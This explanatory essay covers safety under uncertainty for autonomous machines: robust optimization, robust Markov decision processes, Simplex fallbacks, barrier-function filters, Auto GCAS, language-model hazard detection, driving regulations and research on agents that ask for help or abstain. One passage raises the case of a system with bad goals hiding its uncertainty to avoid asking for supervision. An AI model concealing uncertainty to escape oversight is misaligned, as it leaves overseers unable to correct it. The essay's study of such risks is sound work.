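minimize over x: the maximum of E_Q[cost(x)] over all Q within distance ρ of P̂.

In 1958, Herbert Scarf solved an early problem of this kind, in which a shopkeeper knows only the mean and variance of demand. More recent methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance between distributions.

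One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much Q changes the relative weights of the observed outcomes. It makes the calculation easy, because the worst expected cost equals the minimum over a single positive number λ of

λρ + λ ln E_P̂[exp(cost/λ)].

The computer therefore searches over one number instead of infinitely many distributions. But the divergence is infinite if Q gives any weight to an outcome that never occurred in the data. Suppose the training data contained only shallow water and blocked roads. Proceeding then has the lowest loss in every situation that Q can include, so the car proceeds however large ρ makes the set, even when the water is deep.

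The Wasserstein distance avoids this failure. It treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one pile into another. If every flood in the data was 10 centimetres deep, a set with a radius of 2 centimetres includes distributions in which 5 percent of floods are 50 centimetres deep, because moving 5 percent of the weight by 40 centimetres is an average move of 2 centimetres. The set includes these unobserved depths only because the designer chose depth as a variable. It would not include a strong current unless the designer had also represented the water's speed.

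### When one decision leads to another

In the flooded-road table, the decision is final, but a car that stops can decide again a minute later. The standard model for repeated decisions like these is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces each exact transition probability with a set of possible values. Research on the idea goes back to the early 1970s. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes it as a game in which an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities that the sets allow.

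Let V(s) be the lowest total cost that the car can guarantee, on average, from state s. It satisfies the worst-case Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over a of max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of [c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)].

In state s, the car chooses an action a and incurs the cost c(s, a). The adversary then picks a distribution P over next states s′. A factor γ < 1 discounts later costs.

Suppose that waiting at the water's edge carries a penalty of 5 a minute, turning back carries a penalty of 45, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Each minute the water recedes with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, after which the car continues without further penalty. The worst case is 0.3, so the expected penalty for waiting is V = 5 + 0.95 × 0.7 × V, which gives 14.9. The car waits because this is less than 45. It would turn back if the lower end of the range were below about 0.06.

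The equation depends on an assumption called rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the probabilities in each state independently of those in other states. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) credits 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui with showing its role. Without rectangularity, the best action in one state can depend on what happened in others, and even calculating the worst-case cost of a fixed policy can be computationally intractable.

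Rectangularity can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose a road has two dips and a storm left only enough water to fill one of them. Crossing a full dip carries a penalty of 10, and a partly full dip carries a proportionally smaller one. If a share p of the water is in the first dip and 1 − p in the second, the penalty for crossing both is 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10. A rectangular set lets the adversary fill both dips, which raises the penalty to 20. The same problem arises with tyre grip, because a rectangular set lets the adversary choose good or bad grip at each point on the road, whichever does more harm.

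A robust policy also doesn't learn from past observations. If the set is rectangular and also convex (it includes every mixture of its members), an optimal policy can depend on the current state alone. The car at the water's edge would therefore still be waiting after an hour, even though the chance of an hour without improvement would be less than one in a billion if the stated range were right.

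Memory can help if the set of possible probabilities is not convex. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the decision-maker doesn't know which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory is to pick at random every time, which earns 2.4. Picking at random once and remembering the result earns 4.3, out of a possible 4.7. If the set also includes the mixture in which both actions lead to the good state half the time, this advantage disappears in the worst case, because there is nothing to learn. Feldbaum's dual control would still account for the value of learning, but it requires much more computation.

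### Preparing for many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a planning procedure called robust decision making. Planners propose a strategy and simulate it in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, without assigning probabilities to them. They calculate the strategy's regret in each future and use statistical software to find the conditions under which it does badly. Then they revise the strategy and test it again. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for drought and climate change.

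Engineers could test the rule "stop at any water" in the same way, by simulating 10,000 floods with different depths, currents and gaps in traffic. They might find that it fails mostly when the water is shallow and the next vehicle is less than four seconds behind. A revised rule could have the car slow down earlier or pull onto the shoulder. Testing and revising the rule would take weeks, but the car could apply the finished rule immediately.

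The methods differ greatly in how much calculation they leave for the moment of choice.

| Method | Calculation when the system must act | Fast enough for a choice within a second? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, minimax cost, minimax regret | Add or compare the entries of a table | Yes |
| Info-gap | Search for the tolerated error of each action | Yes, for a few uncertain numbers |
| Distributionally robust optimization | Search over one number, or solve a larger program for Wasserstein sets | Usually, for small problems |
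| Robust Markov decision process | Look up an action computed in advance | Yes, but not if the set changes |
| Robust decision making | Apply a rule that planners have already tested | Only the finished rule |

Solving a robust Markov decision process during an event takes much more computation than looking up a precomputed solution. Each round of the standard algorithm multiplies the error by at most the discount factor γ, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes up to 44 rounds if γ is 0.9 and up to 459 if it is 0.99. Every round includes a worst-case search for each state and action, which *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes can be too slow in practice. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows that one standard algorithm takes polynomial time if γ is fixed and the adversary chooses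 separately for every state and action. An exact algorithm that ran in polynomial time without fixing γ would settle the long-standing open question of whether a class of problems called parity games can be solved in polynomial time.

For the simpler rules, filling in the table takes the most time. With 100 possible manoeuvres and 1,000 scenarios, the table has 100,000 entries, which a computer can compare in well under a millisecond. But if simulating each entry takes a tenth of a millisecond, a single processor needs ten seconds to fill the table, about five times as long as the running example allows.

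### Keeping options open

Many engineers would add that the system should prefer actions it can undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave this principle a formal basis in 1974 by showing that if people expect to learn more later, avoiding an irreversible step has a value of its own, even for someone who cares only about the average result.

At the flooded road, a car that knew the true situation before acting would incur a loss of 0, 5 or 50, which averages 4.1 at the training frequencies. Without this knowledge, the lowest average loss it can achieve is 6, so a quick measurement is worth making if it adds less than 1.9 to the loss. If the probability of deep water were 0.20 instead of 0.02, the measurement would be worth making if it added less than 5.2. Pausing is therefore more valuable when the stakes of a wrong guess are higher, provided the pause brings information.

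Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind applied a similar idea to learning agents in 2018. They penalized an agent for losing access to states it could have reached if it had done nothing. The designer doesn't have to list every kind of damage, because breaking a vase and crushing a box both make earlier states unreachable.

The principle works well for a robot holding a fragile object on a table, but less well when the surroundings are moving. A stopped car can start again only if nothing hits it first, which is why stopping has a loss of 70 in the last column. In an unstable system, waiting is also irreversible. The machine in the running example has 0.11 seconds to act from 40 centimetres, and if it waits that long to keep its options open, it loses all of those options. An autonomous system also needs a model to predict which actions it can undo, and that model may be the one that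 has just failed.

### Outcomes that nobody listed

All these rules compare only the outcomes that someone has described. The flooded-road table has no column for fast-rising water, in which a stopped car would float away. Suppose the losses there are 20 for proceeding, 45 for turning back and 100 for stopping. Adding the column raises the highest regret of stopping from 20 to 80, so turning back becomes the minimax-regret choice. Without the column, the car would stop, and no adjustment to the probabilities of the other three situations would reveal the danger.

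A designer could add a column called "something else" to the table, but would have to fill in its costs too. If every action has the same cost in that column, it adds no regret and doesn't change the minimax regret rule's choice. If that shared cost is 100, the minimax cost rule can no longer distinguish between the actions. The column helps only if its costs differ. An engineer might give slower actions lower costs, following Dietterich's advice to remove energy from the system. Before using any of these rules, the engineer therefore has to judge which actions tend to be safe in situations nobody has described.

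## Switching to a safe fallback

An engineer can make that judgement in advance and build the result into the machine as a fallback.

### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, which has two controllers and a switch. The complex controller performs better than the simple one, but nobody can verify it. Engineers can prove that the simple controller will keep the machine safe if it takes over in any state within a known region. The switch lets the complex controller act only while the simple one could still recover from the result. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a new main flight controller and a backup that used the control laws of the older 747.

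The guarantee depends only on the simple controller, the switch and the model behind them, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. The switch also doesn't need to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it reacts to the state the complex controller has put the machine in.

The switch has to act early, however. In the running example, full correction can return the machine from anywhere within half a metre of its line. If τ seconds pass between one check and the earliest moment the simple controller could take over after the next check, then in the worst case the complex controller pushes outwards at full strength for all of that time. This takes the machine from x to (x + 0.5)e^(2τ) − 0.5 metres from its line. The switch must therefore act when the machine is e^(−2τ) − 0.5 metres from the line.

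| Time before the simple controller can take over, τ | Distance at which the switch must act |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 40 cm |
| 0.1 s | 32 cm |
| 0.2 s | 17 cm |
| 0.3 s | 5 cm |
| 0.35 s | No safe distance |

With a delay of 0.35 seconds, the complex controller could put the machine beyond recovery even if it started on the line, so it could never safely be in charge. A weaker fallback also requires switching closer to the line. If the simple controller uses only half the available correction, it can recover the machine only within 25 centimetres of the line, and with a delay of 0.1 seconds the switch must act at 11 centimetres.

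### Computing the recoverable region

Reachability analysis finds the recoverable region by working backwards from failure. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, with a negative sign if the machine has already failed. The calculation starts with V₀ = l and repeats

V_(n+1)(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V_n(next state) }.

The controller picks the correction u, and an imagined opponent picks the disturbance w. If V_n(x) is not negative, the controller has a way of choosing corrections that keeps the machine safe for n steps against every disturbance in the set.

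Suppose the machine in the running example has a wall one metre from the line on each side, no disturbances, and ten steps a second. To avoid hitting a wall in the next step, it must be within 91 centimetres of the line. This limit falls to 68 centimetres for the next 5 steps, 57 for 10 and 51 for 20. As the number of steps grows, the limit approaches half a metre, the edge of the recoverable region.

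A computer usually stores V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values and six need a trillion, which take up about 4 terabytes of memory. A drone has twelve variables, for its position, orientation and their rates of change, so it would need 10²⁴ values. Direct calculation becomes impractical beyond about five or six variables. Engineers can split a system into nearly independent parts, or settle for a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid, that lies inside the true region. They can also train a neural network to approximate V, but they have to check its errors before relying on it.

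More computing power would not remove every obstacle to using reachability tools. As Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, these tools need a precise model of the environment and an explicit definition of failure, neither of which is always available in open surroundings.

### Altering an action as little as possible

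Simplex replaces the complex controller's action completely. A safety filter changes only the part that is dangerous. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a system dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter requires

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and rises with h, so the machine may approach the edge quickly from far away, must slow down as it gets closer, and may not cross. If the policy proposes the action u_p, the filter solves

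minimize ‖u − u_p‖² over all available u that satisfy the inequality.

If the proposed action u_p already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality. Because the inequality is linear in u, finding that action is a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

Suppose the machine in the running example must stay within 40 centimetres of its line. On one side, h = 0.4 − x, and with α(h) = 5h the inequality becomes u ≤ 2 − 7x. Something unfamiliar has caused the policy to err, and it keeps pushing outwards at 0.5 metres per second.

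| Distance from the line | Strongest outward push allowed | Action after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1.0 (no restriction) | 0.5 |
| 20 cm | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 30 cm | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 40 cm | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Not every h gives a valid barrier. If the designer had put the edge at 60 centimetres, the filter would need a correction of −1.2 there, but the machine can only supply −1. A valid barrier has to lie inside the recoverable region, so the designer still has the problem of finding that region.

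The filter also relies on its model. If the true growth rate is 3 instead of 2, the machine can recover only from within 33 centimetres, but the filter still allows it to go to 40. By the time the filter applies full correction, the machine can no longer recover.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related filter on simulated driving. The filter gives each trip a risk budget, divides what remains by the number of steps left, and blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds that amount. It lowers the limit further in dense or rapidly changing traffic. Across four driving tasks, it reduced the average collision rate of a learned policy from 8.2 to 0.7 percent. The paper's theorem assumes that an acceptable fallback action exists in every state the car encounters, which is hard to guarantee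 in practice. The filter can also fail when its risk estimate is wrong.

### Simulating the fallback in advance

With backup barrier functions, the designer supplies a backup controller and a small backup set in which that controller is known to keep the machine safe. At every step, the filter simulates the backup controller from the current state for T seconds. The state counts as safe if the simulated machine never fails and ends inside the backup set. The filter then restricts the policy's actions to those that keep the state safe by this test. Because the filter simulates one path at a time instead of computing the whole recoverable region on a grid, extra variables add much less work.

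A longer simulation certifies more states because the backup controller has more time to bring the machine back, but the model's errors also have more time to build up. In the running example, suppose the backup controller applies full correction towards the line, and the backup set is the positions within 10 centimetres of it. If the model's predicted speed may be wrong by up to 5 centimetres per second, the simulated position may be wrong by up to 0.05 × (e^(2T) − 1)/2 metres after T seconds.

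| Length of the simulation, T | Certified region, exact model | Possible error at the end | Certified region, allowing for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 23 cm | 1 cm | 22 cm |
| 0.5 s | 35 cm | 4 cm | 34 cm |
| 0.7 s | 40 cm | 8 cm | 38 cm |
| 1.0 s | 45 cm | 16 cm | None |

After one second, the possible error is larger than the backup set, so the filter cannot certify even a machine that starts on its line.

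In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (July 2026), Daş, van Wijk and colleagues reduce this error during operation. Their method estimates the system's unknown parameters and keeps a proven limit on the error of each estimate. It simulates the backup controller with the current estimates and widens the safety margin by the largest deviation those limits allow. The margin shrinks as the limits do. Some of the unknown parameters determine how strongly the controls act, so the worst case depends on the action the filter is choosing. Daş and colleagues rewrite this worst case so that the calculation is still a quadratic program.

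The method was tested on a simulated drone that had to work near a wall without getting too close, too low or too tilted. Six parameters were unknown, and the drone was about 59 percent heavier than its model. With no filter, the controller let the drone leave the safe region. An ordinary backup filter intervened too late because it simulated a lighter drone, and the drone sank below its minimum height. The adaptive version of the filter kept the drone safe.

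This is a single simulated example, and the proof has demanding conditions. The designer must know a range for every parameter and supply a backup controller that works across all those ranges. The parameters must also stay constant, so the limits could be wrong for a drone that has just dropped its payload. The filter's quadratic program may have no solution, especially at the start, when the margins are widest. Daş and colleagues recommend switching to the backup controller when that happens, as Simplex would.

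### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best evidence from operational use comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), where the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

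Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds, and the instructor could only shout over the radio. The system recovered the aircraft. Popular Science describes two similar rescues over Nevada, about six months apart.

The Air Force ranked its requirements for the system. The first is to do no harm, so the system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed its limits or put the pilot in danger. The second is not to interfere, so pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation without nuisance activations, and the system may act only when a collision would otherwise follow. Preventing collisions comes last. Ranking it below non-interference makes sense because a pilot who expects needless interventions has a reason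 to switch the system off. To avoid interfering, the system has to wait until almost the last moment and then manoeuvre hard, which requires an accurate model of the aircraft. According to Shapiro, the laboratory's tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

Auto GCAS has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The manufacturer's count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s. These figures are hard to dismiss, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died. But they leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they can't give a success rate. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024)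 attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an intact aircraft into the ground. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of such deaths.

The US Navy will begin installing the system on two types of carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week, and Israel will soon fit it to F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

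Avoiding ground collision is an unusually favourable case for a fallback because the ground does not move, engineers know the aircraft's dynamics well, and climbing is nearly always the right response. A delivery drone that must find somewhere to land may have a good model of its own dynamics, but it lacks the other two advantages.

### Retreats chosen by language models

A barrier function can keep a drone from hitting a roof, but it won't keep the drone from landing on a burning roof unless someone has defined fire as a hazard. Since at least 2023, researchers have used language models to recognize hazards that nobody defined in advance. These models are slow, so the drone has to stay safe while it waits for their output.

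*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that uses a small language model to detect anomalies and a larger one to choose a response. An object detector lists what the camera sees, and the small model converts the list into a vector of numbers. If the vector's similarity to those from earlier normal flights falls below a set threshold, AESOP raises an alarm and uses the larger model to decide whether the drone should continue or make one of several retreats that engineers have defined, such as landing in a field or hovering in a holding area.

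Meanwhile, the planner keeps those retreats available. It calculates a path to each one and requires all the paths to share their first K steps, where K is the longest time the larger model may take to answer. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared section, usually slowing down. Sinha and colleagues proved that every retreat available at the alarm remains available until the answer arrives, and that the drone then reaches the chosen retreat within the planning horizon.

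The simulations covered 500 drone deliveries, with a planning horizon of 4 seconds and a delay of up to 1.5 seconds before the answer arrived. With AESOP, the drone reached the chosen retreat every time. A planner that kept a retreat available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23 percent of cases, and one that looked for a retreat only after detecting danger succeeded in 15 percent.

The 100 percent figure measures how often the drone reached the retreat, not how well the language model chose. In a separate test on written descriptions of scenes, the best model, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, recognized 89 percent of the dangerous anomalies and raised an unnecessary alarm for 10 percent of the harmless ones. It took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer when queried from the drone's computer. At the simulated drone's average speed of 2.5 metres per second, a drone would fly 47 metres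 in that time, compared with less than 4 metres in 1.5 seconds. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Sinha and colleagues used on the real drone, took 3.1 seconds. Newer models may judge better, but the guarantee still requires an upper limit on their response time, and there is no such limit if the network connection is lost.

FORTRESS, by Ganai and colleagues, does its slow reasoning before an alarm. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing places in the camera image, and a reasoning model lists general kinds of danger, such as high temperature or being near a person. The system measures how close descriptions of normal scenes come to each danger, and treats any description that comes unusually close by comparison as unsafe. This let it distinguish a harmless ladder from a person on a ladder, whom a robot could injure. After an alarm, it only has to look up the stored landing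 places and plan a path that avoids the unsafe areas.

| | AESOP | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the retreats | Engineers define each one | Engineers describe the type, and a model finds places |
| Preparation in normal flight | Continuous planning of paths to the retreats | 6 s to find places, 4 to 16 s to list dangers, 4 to 5 s to calibrate |
| Work after the alarm | 3.1 s or 18.9 s for a language model's answer | 0.01 s to check safety, 1.3 s to plan a path |
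| Success in simulation | 100% reached the chosen retreat | Over 90% found a safe path to a roof |

The failures in FORTRESS's simulation occurred when every roof had something unsafe on it. FORTRESS was less dependable at recognizing danger. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best of three models for comparing descriptions averaged 90 percent accuracy across safe and unsafe scenes, while the other two averaged 73 and 66 percent. On synthetic descriptions of scenes around a boat, that same model came last with 72 percent, and another reached 97 percent. An engineer sending a robot somewhere new would therefore not know in advance which model to trust.

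FORTRESS also represents dangers as fixed circles and cannot yet retreat to a moving goal, such as a gap in traffic. It takes 1.3 seconds to plan. A drone can hover during that time, but the machine in the running example would drift from 1 to 13 centimetres. It could still recover if the alarm had come at once.

### Verifying a new controller outside the design conditions

Both systems depend on the machine itself behaving as expected. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method, SAVE, that updates a statistical model of how dangerous situations arise. SAVE divides the design conditions into situations, such as "no large vessels, few small ones, short time to collision" for a ship. Tests provide the probability of moving from each situation to every other one, or to a failure. A program called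 a model checker then calculates whether the chance of failure is within a stated limit.

At sea, SAVE updates these probabilities from what the ship observes. If the limit no longer holds, SAVE finds the situation that exceeds it by the most and treats that situation as a place where the ship must stop. It repeats this until the remaining model satisfies the limit or it has blocked too many situations, then selects a controller that avoids them. In the simulation, the ship made an emergency stop.

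Vázquez and colleagues tested 20 cases in which random changes to the probabilities caused a violation, and SAVE found a controller that met the requirements in 14. But the requirements were extremely lenient, since the chance of a near-collision within the next 50 situations only had to be below 95 percent. The study therefore shows that the procedure works, but not that the ship was safe. SAVE also can't handle new conditions that don't fit its existing list of situations. It can account for other vessels accelerating more often, but not for a floating container that isn't covered by the list.

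### What the rules for driving require

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the goal of a fallback the minimal risk condition. Its 2021 edition defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over, while at levels 4 and 5 the system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. J3016 only supplies definitions, but some US states, including Arizona, legally require cars without a human driver to have this ability.

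ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios that might make a fallback necessary by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers have to find the unknown hazardous ones, handle them in the design or restrict where the car may drive, and then argue that few enough remain. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, object that the standard does not explain how to decide how few is few enough, and that it does not make a car resilient to the hazards nobody has found. Testing alone gives weak assurance, because a company would need about three million hours of representative driving without an unknown hazard to be 95 percent confident that a car meets one less than once in a million hours.

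The binding international rule is UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver remains available, and since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over within 10 seconds, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that limit. The full procedure takes 19 seconds, which is too long for a car that has only two seconds left, but it suits one that can still drive competently and is about to leave its design conditions.

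In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the UN's vehicle forum for a vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, pass an audit of their safety management and report on performance in service. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after member countries receive notice of them, so Regulation 157 still applied at the start of December 2026.

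### When stopping is dangerous

All these rules treat a stopped car as the safest outcome, but the reason for stopping often makes stopping dangerous. Suppose thick fog takes a robotaxi outside its design conditions, and it halts in its lane. A driver behind is travelling at 80 km/h and first sees it from 50 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the driver hits the robotaxi at about 58 km/h. Pulling over is better only if the car can detect what is beside and beneath it. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi that had just struck a pedestrian pulled over and dragged her along the road.

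Many machines cannot stop safely. An airplane needs speed to stay in the air, and a drone that switches off its motors falls. The machine in the running example is lost in under two seconds if it does nothing. A program that halts halfway through transferring money between two accounts may leave the money in neither account. The designer has to work out which state the machine can hold without further decisions, and for how long.

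A fallback also has design assumptions. Auto GCAS needs a correct position and an accurate map, so it cannot protect an aircraft from a new tower that is missing from the map. Learned components, such as those in AESOP and FORTRESS, can misjudge a scene unlike any in their training data. Hodge and colleagues point out that a system's safety guarantees may not hold outside its design conditions. This applies to the fallback too, unless engineers have designed it for a wider range of conditions.

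The main risk with a fallback is that whatever disables the main controller will disable the fallback too. Suppose each fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. But if a tenth of the main controller's failures have a cause that also disables the fallback, such as a blinded camera, both fail on about one trip in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Giving the fallback its own sensors, power supply and computer can therefore improve safety more than refining its control law.

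*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon et al., 2026) suggests that future systems should also monitor whether their own safety requirements still make sense in the current situation. Before stopping, a car might check that the road behind it is clear and the ground beneath it is dry. Engineers can already write such checks for the dangers they know about. For unknown dangers, they can give the machine several fallbacks that depend on different assumptions, so that one false assumption does not disable them all.

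## Asking for help and declining to act

Pulling over safely doesn't settle what a car should do next. In a February 2026 research agenda, Plaut argues that autonomous systems should detect unfamiliar situations and then either ask a person for help or decline to act.

### The argument for asking

The argument's premise is that distribution shift is inevitable. The world keeps changing, so a system may encounter something that did not exist when engineers trained it.

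Training data also can't determine the right action in every new case. Plaut imagines a robot that has learned to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients. Once deployed, it finds a vase on the counter. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the data don't contain the answer.

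Having a person watch each system and step in becomes impractical as the number of systems grows, and people may react too slowly to check every action before it happens. A second AI system could do the checking, but unfamiliar situations may mislead it too.

Plaut concludes that the system itself should request supervision when it needs help, which might let one person supervise many systems. Because help takes time to arrive, the system also has to act cautiously while it waits, either by doing nothing or by following a fallback.

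This approach resembles scalable oversight, the field that studies how people can supervise AI systems too numerous or capable to check directly. Plaut says the difference is that scalable oversight usually relies on the overseer to find problems, whereas here the system has to find them.

Critics might also doubt that there will be enough supervisors. Plaut answers that nobody should deploy a high-stakes system that people can't at least partly supervise. This is a standard for what companies ought to do, but it doesn't make supervisors easier to find. Plaut concedes that commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy such systems anyway, so he also studies how a system can act cautiously when it can't ask for help.

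A harder objection is that a system with bad goals could hide its uncertainty and never ask. Plaut accepts that this is likely, and intends the method as part of training, not as a way to catch misbehaviour after deployment. A system that is unsure of its objective has a reason to ask, because it can learn more about that objective from the answers. But engineers would still have to show that training had produced such a system, and that it would keep asking in conditions unlike those in training.

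The argument also needs a detector that works, and in CoinRun several established detectors did no better than random requests.

### Heaven or Hell

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every action often enough to learn its effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can't be safe when errors are irreparable, using a small example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a state that gives 0 forever. The agent can't leave either state once it gets there, and it has no information about which action leads where.

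Over T steps, the wrong choice loses T − 1 in reward. An agent that guesses has an expected regret of (T − 1)/2, or about half the available reward, however long it runs. It learns which choice was right after one step, too late to use the knowledge. An agent that avoided every untried action would stay out of Hell but could also miss Heaven.

Theorists usually rule out irreparable errors by assuming that the agent can restart after each attempt, that it can reach every state from every other, or that any single error does limited harm. These assumptions suit a video game, but a car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent can avoid an irreparable error by asking one question of someone who knows the answer.

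### Learning from a mentor

Plaut and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Their agent can ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current state. It never observes its reward and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own when both start from the same state.

At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. It gives a weight to each of many candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. The agent then searches its record of past requests for the most similar state in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that state is within a distance ε of the current state, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds it to its record. It also asks at random times so that the learning algorithm keeps being corrected.

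Suppose a car considers only the depth of water on the road, and ε is 2 centimetres. The mentor has told it to proceed at 4 centimetres and to stop at 30. If the algorithm proposes to proceed at 5 centimetres, the car proceeds. If it proposes to proceed at 29 centimetres, the car asks, because the mentor has never chosen to proceed at a similar depth.

The theorem covers states described by n variables. Over T steps, the regret and the number of requests both grow no faster than about

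T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Both are therefore sublinear, which means that their averages per step go to zero. In the long run the agent does nearly as well as the mentor and hardly ever asks.

The proof depends on an assumption called local generalization. Let m(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a there. For any two states s and s′,

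|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

Reusing an answer from a similar state can therefore increase the chance of catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.

When the agent acts without asking, each error adds at most L × ε to the chance of catastrophe. The agent uses a smaller ε for longer runs, and ε shrinks faster than the number of errors grows, so the total added chance goes to zero as the planned run gets longer. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), proved only this result. The newer theorem shows that the agent also earns a high reward. The agent can lose at most the reward of the whole run in a catastrophe, so the regret is at most about T times the added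 chance of catastrophe.

These guarantees weaken as the number of variables grows. With one variable and a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 requests for help, or 3 percent of steps. With the 12 variables that describe a drone's motion, it gives requests on 59 percent of steps, and that share would not fall to 10 percent until the drone had taken 10²⁶ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also must measure similarity between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector.

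The theorem also requires the mentor's answer to arrive before the agent acts, so it gives no guarantee for a machine that will leave its recoverable region before anyone replies.

### Declining to act without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) removed the mentor and gave the agent a safe way to abstain. For each input, the agent either follows a policy it learned earlier or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, and the agent doesn't learn what acting would have earned. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

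The origin represents a completely familiar input, where acting is known to be beneficial, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The result depends on assuming Lipschitz continuity, which here means the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance. Rewards can therefore become very bad far from the origin, but they can't drop suddenly.

The algorithm draws a ball around the origin with a radius of ln T, where T is the number of decisions, and divides it into small cubes. Outside the ball, the agent always abstains. Inside, it acts and keeps the average reward for each cube. It stops acting in a cube once the average is so low that neither noise nor variation within the cube could explain it. The regret grows no faster than about

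T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T).

The last term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside the ball. The total is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs.

Two further theorems show why the agent has to be cautious and when caution fails. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that their average distance is infinite, an algorithm that always acts on the first input can have infinite expected regret. But if every input lies at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because acting might earn 1 every time or lose about L × T, and the agent can find out which only by risking the loss.

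The guarantee allows more harm than the word "safe" suggests. With a million decisions, the ball has a radius of about 14, so one exploratory action can cause a loss of about 14 L. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. But a car's later trips would not make a crash acceptable to its passenger. The proof also assumes that inputs are independent draws from one distribution, whereas a car in a flood may meet one flooded street after another.

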